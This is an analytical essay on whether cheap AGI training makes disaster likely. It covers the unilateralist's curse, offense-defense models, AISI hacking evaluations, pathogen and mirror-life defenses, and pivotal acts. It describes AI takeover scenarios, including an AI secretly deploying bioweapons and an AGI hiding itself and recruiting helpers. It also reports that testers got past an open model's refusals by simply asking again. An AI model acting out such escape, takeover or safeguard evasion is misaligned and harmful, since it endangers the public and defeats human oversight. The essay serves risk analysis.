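A reckless builder accepts too high a risk of disaster without wanting one, usually because other people would bear most of the harm. Such builders are probably far more common than members of the residual. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it some fraction of their yearly income but devastates civilization if half the world takes it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1 percent would tempt half the population.

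Fear, like greed, can lead people to risk disaster. Before the first atomic test, Manhattan Project physicists checked whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and calculated that it would not. Bostrom asks what their leaders would have done if the calculation had shown a 1 percent chance of ending all life, and ten more years of study could have settled the question. He thinks they might have gone ahead, because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first.

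Even a few reckless builders can be dangerous. If five firms race each other and each accepts a 1 percent risk of causing disaster every year, the chance of disaster within 30 years is 78 percent. An argument for monopoly based on recklessness would therefore apply well before training became cheap. Recklessness would also be a reason to trust the winner less, since the winner might be the firm that had accepted the most risk.

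### Careful builders who misjudge

Careful people also make mistakes. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield 6 megatons, and at most 8. It yielded 15. They had assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not add to the explosion, but it added more than the other did.

When several people can each take the same action alone, one person's mistake is enough to make a harmful action happen. This is the unilateralist's curse, described in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). In the paper's model, each agent wants only the common good and acts if the action seems beneficial. Whether a harmful action happens therefore depends on the agent who most overestimates its value.

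Suppose that launching a certain AGI would do harm, with a true value of −1. Each builder independently estimates this value with a normally distributed error that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A single builder will wrongly judge the launch beneficial about 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one builder makes this mistake is about 50 percent with four builders and 82 percent with ten. Even though no builder is biased or ill-intentioned, the group launches too often because any one of them can launch alone.

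One of the paper's historical examples is Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 and reportedly said that a few could do little harm. Many others could have done the same before him but had not.

Bostrom and colleagues also describe how agents who know about the curse can counter it by demanding a higher estimated value before acting, just as a sensible bidder at an auction offers less because the winner has probably overestimated the prize. Under the paper's assumptions, each of four agents should act only if its estimate is above 1. In the AGI example, a builder would then launch only if its error exceeded 2, and the chance that at least one of the four launches falls from 50 to 9 percent. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse is not a general feature of groups of agents, because those who account for their own fallibility act more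 cautiously.

The cure works less well for AGI than for the four agents in the paper. A builder has to know roughly how many others face the same decision, but some AGI projects would be secret. It also has to believe that the others are holding back. If it expects a rival to launch anyway, holding back would give up the lead without protecting anyone.

One objection is that lone mavericks have done the world a lot of good. Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most of his peers with access presumably thought it wrong. They concede that applying their principle to history might not have improved things, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes this concession central to its case. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures. A better reply for AGI is that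 the historical record comes from societies that survived their mavericks’ mistakes, so it is weak evidence about mistakes that a society would not survive.

### What a published safety method would change

If researchers published a cheap, reliable way to keep an AGI under its builder's control, careful builders would adopt it, and most of the accident risk would disappear. The part of p that comes from malice would remain.

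Suppose p is one in 100,000 and nine-tenths of it comes from accidents. If every builder used the method and it prevented every accident, p would fall to one in a million, and the chance of disaster among 10,000 builders over 30 years would fall from 95 to 26 percent. If builders responsible for a tenth of the accident risk ignored the method, the chance would be 43 percent. These are large gains, but they depend on the assumed split between accident and malice, and nobody knows the true split either.

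A method that makes AGIs follow orders might also make malicious builders more dangerous, because it would work for every owner. Without it, they couldn't direct an AGI at a target and could well be its first victims. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* takes its title from this problem. Keeping the method secret wouldn't solve it, because careful builders would then go without the method too.

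### When builders fail together

The formula assumes that builders' risks are independent, but builders would read the same papers, copy the same software and share the same blind spots. *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* argues that the alignment of the first advanced AI (whether it has the aims its makers intended) is likely to be highly correlated with the alignment of all later ones. The correlation would be imperfect, since someone could retrain an aligned AI into a dangerous one.

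To allow for a shared risk, we list the possible values of p, calculate the chance of disaster for each, and average the results according to how likely each value is:

chance of at least one disaster = 1 − Σ wᵢ·exp(−N·pᵢ·q·T)

Here wᵢ is the probability that pᵢ is the true value for everyone. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that controlling an AGI is so hard that p is one in 10,000, and a 90 percent chance that it is so easy that p is zero. The average p is still one in 100,000, but the chance of at least one disaster among 10,000 builders over 30 years falls from 95 percent to 10 percent. Adding another million builders would leave it at about 10 percent, because they add no risk if control is easy, and if control is hard, a disaster is almost certain even without them.

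Sotos claims the opposite, that any spread of values around an average p makes survival less likely. He is right if p differs between builders, although the effect is tiny when every p is small. But if all builders share the same p and we are unsure what it is, a spread of possible values makes survival more likely.

Shared risk makes disaster less certain when there are many builders, but it also weakens the case for a monopoly. At the extreme, a flaw in the common method would make the first AGI uncontrollable whoever built it, so a sole builder would be in as much danger as 10,000. Malicious use fits this pattern less well. People who want to destroy or conquer have separate motives, so the risks they pose are closer to independent, although one spectacular attack might inspire others. The simple formula therefore works best for malicious use, which is the part of p that a safety method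 can't remove.

A modest form of step 2 is sound, because each extra builder adds some risk if p and q are fixed. To say that disaster is nearly certain, a proponent must also show that p is not tiny, that most of the risk is independent, and that one disaster is enough. Even the modest form assumes that q stays fixed as N grows, but some of the new builders would use their AGIs to protect people. If they made defense strong enough, q could fall faster than N rises.

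## Whether defense could keep pace

According to step 3, defense cannot stop every dangerous AGI, so someone must prevent such AGIs from being built. How good a defense would have to be depends on how many dangerous AGIs it faces. In the earlier example, 10,000 builders who each posed a yearly risk of one in 100,000 would launch about three in 30 years, and without any defense the chance of disaster was 95 percent. If defenders stopped nine in ten (q = 0.1), the chance would fall to 26 percent. If they stopped 99 in 100, it would fall to 3 percent. But a million builders would launch about 300 dangerous AGIs, and the same 99 percent defense would leave a 95 percent chance of disaster.

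Optimists therefore don't need a perfect defense, but they need one that improves about as fast as builders multiply.

### The attacker picks the target

An attacker can choose the weakest point, so defenders have to guard every point. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Otto Barten and Sammy Martin (2025) turn this into a "single domain theorem", under which offense defeats the whole defense if it wins in even one domain that is enough for a takeover. This is true almost by definition, so it leaves open whether such a domain exists.

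A defense that is good on average can be worthless if attackers can choose their weapon. Suppose defenders have three independent layers against engineered pathogens, such as screening DNA orders, watching for outbreaks and cleaning indoor air, and each layer fails 10 percent of the time. On average, one attack in 1,000 gets through all three. But if the attacker could switch to a weapon that defenders stop only half the time, half of those attacks would succeed, and a fourth layer against pathogens would not help.

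In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) uses the phrase "recipes for ruin" for simple, inexpensive instructions that an ordinary person or small group could follow to do catastrophic damage. He worries that some could be "dominant", meaning extremely difficult to defend against no matter what other technologies exist. His extreme example is a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, which he considers logically possible but implausible. He thinks self-replicating machines that are easy to make and hard to stop are more plausible, because something similar has happened twice on Earth, at the origin of life and when early organisms filled the atmosphere with oxygen.

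Nielsen expects people to discover recipes for ruin eventually, and thinks superintelligence would make that happen sooner. He admits that he can't fully argue for this intuition and that it varies with people's training. He suspects that physicists and chemists have a stronger sense than economists of how much about the physical world remains undiscovered. He also notes that a recipe's danger depends on what people have already done. A pathogen that devastates one population may do nothing to an immune one, and a missile shield is more useful if it is built before the missiles. He therefore favors speeding up safety along with capabilities, which he calls "coceleration".

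### Does defense cost exponentially more?

The essay on offense-dominant weapons makes the stronger claim that, as threats and actors multiply, spending on defense has to grow exponentially while spending on offense grows only linearly. In one of its examples, an attacker launches two pandemics at once, which is much cheaper than preparing for several. In another, an attacker beats missile defense with faster missiles, more missiles, or a bomb in a shipping container docked next to Washington.

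The essay doesn't show why the cost of defense would grow exponentially with the number of threats, and it is hard to see why it would. If guarding against each kind of threat costs the same amount, guarding against ten kinds costs ten times as much as guarding against one. Costs would grow exponentially if every combination of threats needed its own defense, since ten threats can occur alone or together in 1,023 ways. But the same defense can work against a combination, as clean indoor air would slow two simultaneous pandemics just as it slows one.

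The missile example can be checked with a model that Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, take from the military literature. The attacker fires A missiles and the defender spreads D interceptors evenly among them. Each interceptor destroys its missile with probability P, and each surviving missile hits with probability Q:

expected hits = Q·A·(1 − P)^(D/A)

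Suppose every surviving missile hits and each interceptor works half the time. To keep the expected number of hits below one, the defender needs 4 interceptors for each of 10 missiles, 7 for each of 100, and 10 for each of 1,000. The totals are 40, 700, and 10,000, so an attack 100 times larger requires 250 times as many interceptors, which is more than proportional but far from exponential.

The pessimistic argument does not require defense costs to grow exponentially. If guarding against ten threats cost $100 billion each per year, the world would pay $1 trillion a year while an attacker paid for one attempt. That ratio heavily favors the attacker, but the total is a little under 1 percent of world output, and people already accept that protecting a city costs far more than setting fire to it. The ratio matters less than whether some threat exists that no affordable sum would stop. Nielsen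 worries about such a threat, and that worry does not depend on how costs grow.

Defenders must also obey laws that attackers ignore. But the largest developers would have far more compute than a lone builder. The cluster in the earlier $1 billion example has 15,000 times as many chips as a builder with ten H100s.

### When more effort favors defense

AI would raise the effort available to both sides, so it matters how the balance shifts when both do more. Garfinkel and Dafoe worked this out for "zero days", software flaws that attackers know about and the people responsible for the software don't. Suppose a system has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D and repairs them. If both search at random and independently, the attacker's expected number of usable flaws is:

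usable flaws = A × (1 − D/N)

If a system has 100 flaws and an attacker and a defender each find 10 independently, the attacker will have, on average, 9 that the defender missed. If each finds 50, the attacker will have 25, but if each finds 90, the number falls back to 9, and at 100 it is zero. More effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern OD-scaling, for "offensive-then-defensive".

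They found the same pattern in a model of ground invasion. An attacker can mass troops at a gap in a thinly held border, but a defender with enough troops to hold every point densely leaves no gaps. They suggest that France might have fared better in 1940 if both sides had spent twice as much, because cost was one reason the fortified Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also state four conditions that together guarantee the pattern. A fully defended point must hold. With enough spending, the defender must be able to cover every point. At lower spending, the attacker must be able to find gaps. The attack as a whole must succeed to some degree if it succeeds at any point, and fail otherwise. Missile defense probably doesn't meet the second condition, because interceptors get in one another's way, so adding missiles on both sides keeps favoring the attacker.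 Drone swarms might meet it. They leave attacks with pathogens to future work.

Their model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the contest, that each side acts once, and that there is only one attacker. The last assumption matters most for step 3. If defenders have repaired 90 of 100 flaws, a hostile builder who finds one flaw at random has a 10 percent chance of finding one that still works. With 50 such builders searching separately, the chance that at least one finds a working flaw is 99.5 percent. Even if defenders have repaired 99 flaws, the chance is still 39 percent. Defense therefore gains the advantage much later in a world with many builders than it would between two rivals.

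Their analysis of automated bug-hunting is more encouraging. If attackers and defenders use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws. This helps the defender, because a flaw that both have found is no longer a zero day.

### Which side is ready first

Defenders who could win eventually may still lose if the attack comes first. A simple timing model describes a leader whose AGI arrives first and a laggard whose AGI arrives some time later. If the leader uses its AGI to build defenses and the laggard attacks, the attack succeeds only if:

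lag + attack time < defense time

Suppose the laggard is six months behind the leader, an attack takes three months to prepare and a defense takes eight. The attack then comes a month after the defense is ready. If the lag shrinks to four months, the attack comes a month before the defense is ready and succeeds. The time an AGI needs to become powerful enough to act doesn't affect the comparison because both sides need it.

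The same lead would also help a leader that chose to attack. The leader would win if its attack time were less than the lag plus the laggard's defense time. With the original figures, its attack would be ready after three months, and the laggard's defenses would not be ready until month 14. In this model, the lead therefore protects others only if the leader can be trusted.

The model makes defense look easier than it would be by treating it as one project that ends when the leader is safe. Step 3 is about protecting everyone, which takes as long as the slowest essential measure. If an AI could repair the world's critical software in two months but builders needed five years to fit hospitals and schools with better ventilation, defending against pathogens would still take five years.

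### Defensive acceleration

The best-known case for defense is Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025). Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, advocates defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which means speeding up the technologies that protect people. He criticizes the pessimistic ending of the scenario *AI 2027*, in which an AI called Consensus-1 secretly infects almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons and then triggers them with a chemical spray.

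His main objection is that in the scenario, the leading AI's powers grow enormously while everyone else's ability to protect themselves stays about the same, even though the scenario includes cures for cancer and aging by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings by then.

Vitalik thinks defenses could work without winning outright, because a high probability of even partial failure would deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose. He sets three conditions for success: the leading AI doesn't control every local security force, can't immediately hack everyone else's defenses, and hasn't persuaded people that they needn't defend themselves. Since defense is hopeless mainly where one actor gets far ahead, he concludes that spreading AI technology helps keep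 a balance. He prefers defenses that protect potential victims ("armor the sheep") to those that go after potential attackers ("hunt down all the wolves").

One reader who shared his worry about a single dominant AI replied that offense generally beats defense with AI, and hoped for international regulation instead. Seth Herd, whose earlier essay asked whether we die even if we solve alignment, commented on Barten and Martin's post that he thinks defenses like these would work against AGI but not against a superintelligence that can invent and plan at a truly superhuman level. He expects them to add months to years of safety, which he still considers valuable.

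This case also differs from the one in step 3. The opponent in *AI 2027* is a single AI that wants to survive and rule, so a messy attack would be a bad bet for it. Someone in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual might be content with a messy attack that killed a billion people, so the prospect of partial failure wouldn't deter them. However, the argument about the second-strongest AI is stronger against a lone builder, because the defenders would include the world's strongest AIs.

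*You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* draws on the study of war to object to defensive acceleration. It argues that technologies have no fixed balance, that defensive ones such as anti-ballistic missiles can be very destabilizing, and that peace comes from statecraft rather than invention. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two rival states. In the model, states are best off when defense has a large advantage and worst off when offense has a moderate advantage, because they then pay for large armies and any wars they fight are large. Improving a weak defense could therefore make matters worse for a while.

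These objections apply to states that watch and respond to one another. A missile shield threatens a rival by weakening the rival's ability to retaliate, but better ventilation threatens nobody. The first of the two essays makes partial exceptions for AI and especially biotechnology, where it describes some defensive acceleration as very promising.

### Buying time to adapt

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner agrees with the pessimists that advanced AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release novel pathogens, and that a single attack could be catastrophic. But she rejects the conclusion that the only answer is to keep such AI out of people's hands indefinitely.

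Her reason is that any fixed capability keeps getting cheaper. A government can watch the few companies that train the best models, but a terrorist needs only one that is good enough. She asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb required less uranium every year. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* makes the related point that nuclear nonproliferation was enormously costly and was enforceable only because weapons depend on enriched uranium.

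Toner proposes preparing during what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between when it becomes clear what an AI will be able to do and when dangerous people can use a similar one. For cybersecurity, her examples include training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best models into defensive software, and planning how an economy would recover from a major attack. For biosecurity, they include screening DNA orders, developing vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens, and stockpiling protective equipment. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers these only as a sketch.

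She thinks developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open release of a new capability, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting the capability earlier. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) recommend a similar change of emphasis in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They argue that controlling which AI systems exist becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, so societies should also reduce the harm a capability would do at any given level of spread.

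Toner concedes that she is pessimistic about our chances if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive together within a few years. She is much less hopeful about machines that escape control than about people who misuse them, because humanity has long experience with dangerous tools but none with things smarter than itself. Her proposal therefore addresses the malicious part of the risk, p, better than the accidental part.

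### How long the buffer is

Researchers can measure one version of the buffer, the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model of similar ability. People can use a closed model only through its developer, but anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on private machines and remove its safeguards. Epoch AI put the lag at about four months in May 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) then measured the lag in hacking ability.

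AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports that GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best closed models of four months earlier. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, and the hardest usually require a professional with ten years of experience. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released a little under seven months before it. AISI had found lags of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

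In some ways, the lag offers less protection than its length suggests. A simulated attack cost about $85 in computing fees with the closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model. When V4-Pro refused a task, the testers usually only had to ask again. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models. But it tested only a few models and only their hacking ability, and it warned that open models might not match the large jumps that closed ones had made in April 2026.

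A lag of four to seven months is short compared with almost any public works project, and in the timing model it would protect only against attacks that defenders can counter quickly. Toner's buffer can be longer, because it begins when people can forecast a capability clearly rather than when a company releases it. The measured lag also depends on firms choosing to give their models away. A builder who had to train an equivalent model from scratch on a small budget would take years longer at the rates given earlier. But if Byrnes is right that the first brain-like AGI will be cheap to train, defenders might have no buffer beyond the time it takes others to learn the method.

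### Attack and defense in software

AISI tests how well models carry out long attacks on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks with planted weaknesses. In one range, The Last Ones, a model that has already gained entry must carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. With a limit of 10 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), GPT-4o, released in 2024, completed fewer than two steps on average. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed nearly ten with the same limit.

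In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps in runs limited to 100 million tokens, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The later Mythos version was also the first model to solve a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts each, luck could explain the difference between three successes and six, but not the progress from two steps to 32.

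AISI also makes estimates like METR's of the length of hacking task that a model can complete 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and the two newer models have since beaten that trend. The estimates for long tasks depend on six tasks of eight hours or more, and for most tasks in the set AISI used experts' guesses of how long they take instead of timing people.

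These results measure attacks on test networks that have no staff watching for intruders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI says its evidence doesn't show how the same abilities would fare against defended, real-world systems. So the tests are good evidence that AI attackers are improving quickly, but weak evidence about the balance between attack and defense, because they measure only attack.

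There is less evidence about defenders, but it is encouraging. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used several frontier models to look for security mistakes in a test copy of their own research platform, and found and fixed several real ones. Some defenders can use the strongest models before the public can. The version of Mythos that solved both ranges also went to Anthropic's partners, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Defenders with early access can use the lag to find and fix weaknesses. Early access doesn't help a hospital or water company that doesn't have it, or that has nobody to act on what the model finds.

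Vitalik is optimistic that defense will win in the long run. He expects developers to run superhuman bug-finders on their code before releasing it, leaving attackers nothing to find. His evidence is a decline in bugs per thousand lines of code, taken from a survey by an AI research tool, so it deserves little weight. He grants that bugs will persist where designers can't say exactly what they want and in software where safety isn't critical, but he argues that neither exception covers the systems that keep people alive. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model supports his long-run prediction, provided that defenders find flaws faster than programmers add them. It also predicts an earlier period when attackers gain, and AISI's numbers are consistent with the world being in that period.

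### From present systems to superintelligence

Results like these can show how fast AI hacking is improving, how quickly a capability spreads, and whether defenders use the time they get. They can also refute claims that a particular task is beyond AI. They can't show whether a superintelligence would find a dominant recipe for ruin, because every test has a solution that people already know. Nielsen makes the more general point that any route to catastrophe we can describe in detail takes no superhuman intelligence to find.

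Pessimists can't name the attack that would beat every defense, and optimists can't list the defenses that a superintelligent defender would invent. But greater intelligence may speed up attack more than defense. An attacker's AI might need only to design a weapon and make a small amount of it, while a defender's AI has to get new equipment into buildings and new medicines into billions of people. Software is easier to defend in this respect because a fix can spread over the internet in hours, so success there would be little evidence that defenders could protect bodies and buildings.

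### Persuasion

An AI that could talk people into anything might not need weapons. Vitalik proposes giving people their own loyal AIs that warn them of manipulation, and mentions a Taiwanese phone app that checks messages for scams and rumors. People would then have a slightly weaker AI helping them against a super-persuader. He also wants less centralized media, so that no single channel reaches everyone. Getting everyone to use a defensive AI quickly would be difficult, but he thinks equipping politicians, officials and some company staff might be enough.

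He has no evidence yet that a weaker AI can protect someone from a stronger one. Barten and Martin rate the balance between persuading and protecting an individual as unclear. They call their table of estimates speculative, and they wrote the post containing it partly with AI.

How much protection defenders need depends on what the persuader wants. To stop a country from defending itself, an AI would have to win over most of the people in charge, so a defense that protected two-thirds of them could be enough. To obtain a dangerous material, it might have to win over only one laboratory worker, and the attacker could again choose the weakest point. Persuasion therefore threatens the optimists' argument in step 3 more as a way around other defenses than as a weapon in itself.

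### Engineered pathogens

Vitalik's most concrete numbers are for airborne disease. He estimates that cleaning the air with ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps could cut transmission by a factor of 4. Telling infected people within hours to stay home could cut it by a factor of 3, and strengthening the immune system in the lungs and airways by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, which he expects to be enough to stop every existing airborne disease, even measles.

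A person with measles infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so dividing that number by 18 brings it to one or less, and the outbreak shrinks. But the calculation assumes the measures reach everyone. If each measure reached only 70 percent of the transmission it is meant to prevent, together they would divide transmission by about 5 instead of 18, and each person with measles would still infect two to four others. A hostile designer could also aim for a disease that spreads faster than measles, or one that doesn't travel through the air.

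Vitalik acknowledges that a full biological war waged by an AI would be extremely dangerous whatever people did. His measures would still make most epidemics smaller and slower, leaving more time for vaccines. Nobody can now calculate whether that would keep deaths from an engineered epidemic below Bostrom's threshold of 15 percent of humanity.

Barten and Martin think biology strongly favors offense at present. Toner thinks the buffer for known pathogens has already begun, and cites OpenAI's warning in early 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Even with that help, novices would still need materials and laboratory work.

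An AGI can't kill anyone with a design alone. Its owner has to buy, build or steal something, so defenders can intervene after the AGI exists and before the weapon does, for example by screening DNA orders. Step 3 skips this stage and goes straight from the failure of defense to preventing dangerous AGIs altogether. An AGI that could recruit helpers, forge paperwork and set up front companies would be harder to stop at this stage than a human terrorist, but the stage would still exist.

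### Mirror life

Mirror life is a hypothetical form of life, such as bacteria, built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognize it, so it could spread through soil, plants, animals and people. The essay on offense-dominant weapons treats it as the obvious next move for an attacker once people have solved ordinary pandemics, and warns that anyone could then destroy the biosphere from home.

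Vitalik concedes that his biological arguments don't cover mirror life. He replies that it couldn't deliver the sudden, clean victory that *AI 2027* describes, and that he finds it intuitively clearer how to defend against it, but he doesn't say how. The first reply applies to an AI that wants to take over without a fight, but not to someone who wants to do as much damage as possible, who could still use mirror life to cause a catastrophe over ten years. Most of his other measures wouldn't help either. Filters and quarantine interrupt transmission between people, and an organism that lived in farmland wouldn't depend on that.

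Of the threats discussed here, mirror life comes closest to a dominant recipe for ruin. Defenders might develop antibiotics that work against mirror bacteria, but they could hardly treat every forest and field. The best protection would be to prevent anyone from creating the first organism. One such threat would be enough to make the pessimists right that defense alone can't protect the world. Even then, preventing every unauthorized AGI might not be necessary, because an enforcer might instead control the laboratory materials and equipment that mirror life requires. Those controls would need the cooperation of every country with a capable laboratory, and would work only as long as no AGI found a way to make the organism without the restricted materials and equipment.

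## Why prevention is said to need one dominant power

According to step 4, only the holder of a decisive strategic advantage can prevent every dangerous AGI. An enforcer would have to find the builders, stop each one in time, do so in every country, and continue for as long as the danger lasts. Most of this work requires intrusive power over ordinary people, which is different from being stronger than every other state.

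### What an enforcer would have to do

Once training takes only ten chips, an enforcer has to see inside ordinary offices and homes to find the people building AI. A government can do this to its own citizens without any advantage over its neighbors, if it has enough police and the public tolerates them.

Two police officers could stop a builder early on by unplugging ten chips, but they would have little time to do it. A training run like the one Byrnes expects would take a couple of weeks, and the builder could then copy the finished AGI to other machines. An enforcer that arrives a month late may face an AGI that has hidden itself and begun to recruit helpers.

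The enforcer might not have to catch everyone, but the remaining risk depends on who escapes. In the earlier example of 10,000 builders, catching 99 percent at random would cut the chance of disaster from 95 to 3 percent. But people who plan an attack have the most reason to hide. If all of the risk came from 100 builders and those 100 escaped, the chance would still be 95 percent after the enforcer had caught the other 9,900.

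Overwhelming power matters most for the third task. Some government may refuse to police its builders, or may be a builder itself. Others can try to persuade it, pay it or threaten it, but if that fails, they have to defeat it. If it has nuclear weapons, that means disarming it or accepting the risk of retaliation. Step 4 therefore assumes that at least one capable government will refuse until it is defeated, because otherwise a treaty could be enough.

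A coalition can also hold a decisive strategic advantage. If all the major powers joined one, it would be far stronger than any remaining builder, and step 4 would be true almost by definition. In that form, the argument supports a race between those powers only if they can't agree.

The last task, keeping enforcement going, is easy to underestimate. If there is a 1 percent chance each year that enforcement breaks down, through a coup, a war or a loss of interest, the chance of a breakdown within 50 years is 39 percent. Reducing that to 5 percent requires a yearly chance of about one in a thousand. Great power helps an enforcer survive its enemies, but it helps less against neglect or corruption within.

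### A single act or permanent policing

A pivotal act is supposed to avoid the need for endless enforcement. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher who opposes the idea, defines it in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* as a single, large, world-changing act sufficient to move humanity from a dangerous path to a safer one. One person, institution or AI system carries it out. Yudkowsky more specifically requires the act to prevent any other AGI from destroying the world a year later.

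Yudkowsky uses burning all GPUs as a stand-in for a real pivotal act, to show roughly how much power one would take. He does not recommend it. When Critch challenged him, he said he had used the phrase to be frank about how scary these acts are.

Yudkowsky also claims that there are no "pivotal weak acts", meaning acts that would stop every other AGI project using an AI too limited to be dangerous. He argues that changing the world that much takes a lot of power, and an AI with that much power is too powerful for weakness to make it safe. If a weak act existed, people could probably perform it today. He gives the example of releasing GPT-4 on Twitter to argue well about everything, which might improve public debate but wouldn't stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later, or an open-source group from doing so a year after that.

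Critch thinks this is correct. But the claim assumes that a single act must be enough on its own. A modest AI that helped inspectors detect hidden training runs would fail Yudkowsky's test, yet it might still determine whether a treaty works.

People use the term both for gaining permanent control of the world and for the much easier goal of preventing anyone else from gaining it for the foreseeable future. Burning all GPUs would achieve only the second, and only for a while, because people would still know how to make chips and would start again. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, assumes that a chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to bring into operation. If AGI needed 150,000 chips, an act that also destroyed the factories might therefore prevent it for a decade. If AGI needed only ten, the enforcer would have to find every spare chip,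 and the danger would return with the first new batch.

So cheap training undermines the single act. To have a lasting effect, the act would have to set up something that kept finding and stopping builders, which would be permanent policing.

The act itself would also be hard to carry out. Stuxnet, a computer worm, destroyed perhaps a tenth of Iran's uranium centrifuges, although its makers knew exactly which machines they were attacking. A pivotal cyberattack would have to work on almost every AI project in the world, including those that keep their computers off the internet and store backups elsewhere. Physical attacks with new kinds of machines would require factories. A superintelligence could shorten the design work, but it would still have to wait for parts and test the machines repeatedly. Skeptics infer that rivals or the nearest government would notice the preparations and step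 in.

### When striking first would be necessary

Even those who favor a pivotal act need a reason to act before a dangerous AGI exists, and not after it misbehaves. The reason depends on what weapons an AGI could make. The argument requires at least one weapon that meets this condition:

(offense dominance or intelligence dominance) and low startup cost

Offense dominance is the advantage of attack over defense. Intelligence dominance means that a slightly smarter side beats a much better-equipped one. Suppose two AIs fight with fleets of drones, and one is 50% smarter than the other. The world's defenders own most of the factories, so they can win if the less intelligent AI needs only twice as many drones to compensate, but probably not if it needs a thousand times as many.

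Startup cost is what it takes to develop and use the weapon. If every dangerous weapon were as expensive and conspicuous to make as a nuclear bomb, the world could ban the weapons without restricting AGIs. But if even one is cheap or easy to make in secret, there may be no step to intercept between the AGI and the attack.

Pessimists expect some weapon to meet the condition because the attacker picks the weapon. They add that the balance between attack and defense can change. Firearms ended the dominance of armored knights, and each new generation of AI could find new weapons that upset the balance again. A defensive advantage might therefore last only a few months.

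Past wars give some reason for optimism. Russia had many ways to attack Ukraine, but none let it conquer the country. German submarines did enormous damage to Allied shipping in the First World War, but Germany still lost. Pessimists reasonably reply that Russia wanted to take Ukraine, not annihilate it, and that its nuclear weapons would be enough to annihilate it. They also suspect that the historical record is misleading, because wars that one side could win with a single attack would end too quickly to leave many examples.

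This argument supports acting early, but it doesn't show who should act. A coalition of governments that stopped dangerous projects before they finished would meet its requirements as well as a single dominant power would.

### Why the first AGI might not be used

Seth Herd, who thinks widely shared AGI could kill us even if it reliably obeys its owners, doubts that anyone will perform a pivotal act in time. He expects AI to improve fairly gradually, so the first AGI won't be able to build tiny robots that melt chips. It would have to hack into rival projects and then set up elaborate monitoring to prevent new ones. Such an attempt could fail or escalate to nuclear war.

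He also doubts that the people in charge would dare to order a takeover of the world. A company's managers might be too frightened ever to do it, even after their AGI had explained the consequences of letting others catch up. A government would be more likely to try, but also more likely to start a war in the process. If nobody acts, he expects AGIs to spread until some owner attacks first and probably wins.

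A reader found a contradiction in this. If attacking first wins, then the attack is itself a pivotal act, so pivotal acts can't be very difficult. If they are too difficult, the attacker can't stop new rivals from appearing, so attacking first doesn't win. Herd replied that an act can be possible but still bloody and dangerous, so careful people would put it off. The delay might make it bloodier, and someone with fewer scruples might then go first.

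The reply removes the contradiction, but the obstacle is now that decent people hesitate, rather than that early AGIs are too weak. The monopoly would then tend to go to whoever hesitated least, which makes the unstated sixth step, that a monopoly is not itself a catastrophe, harder to defend.

Herd's hopes depend on AGI having few owners. He thinks a handful of governments might perform a pivotal act together by declaring a worldwide halt to other AGI projects and using their own AGIs to enforce it with as little force as possible. They would share the benefits widely to win support. He expects them to agree only if talking to a superhuman AGI makes the danger obvious to the people in power. He had found no argument that this was likely, and asked readers to supply one.

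### Needing a monopoly and holding one

Cheap training makes a monopoly seem more necessary to its proponents, because more groups can build general AI and they are harder to detect. But it also makes a monopoly harder to hold, because it removes the scarce input that an enforcer could control and shortens the leader's head start.

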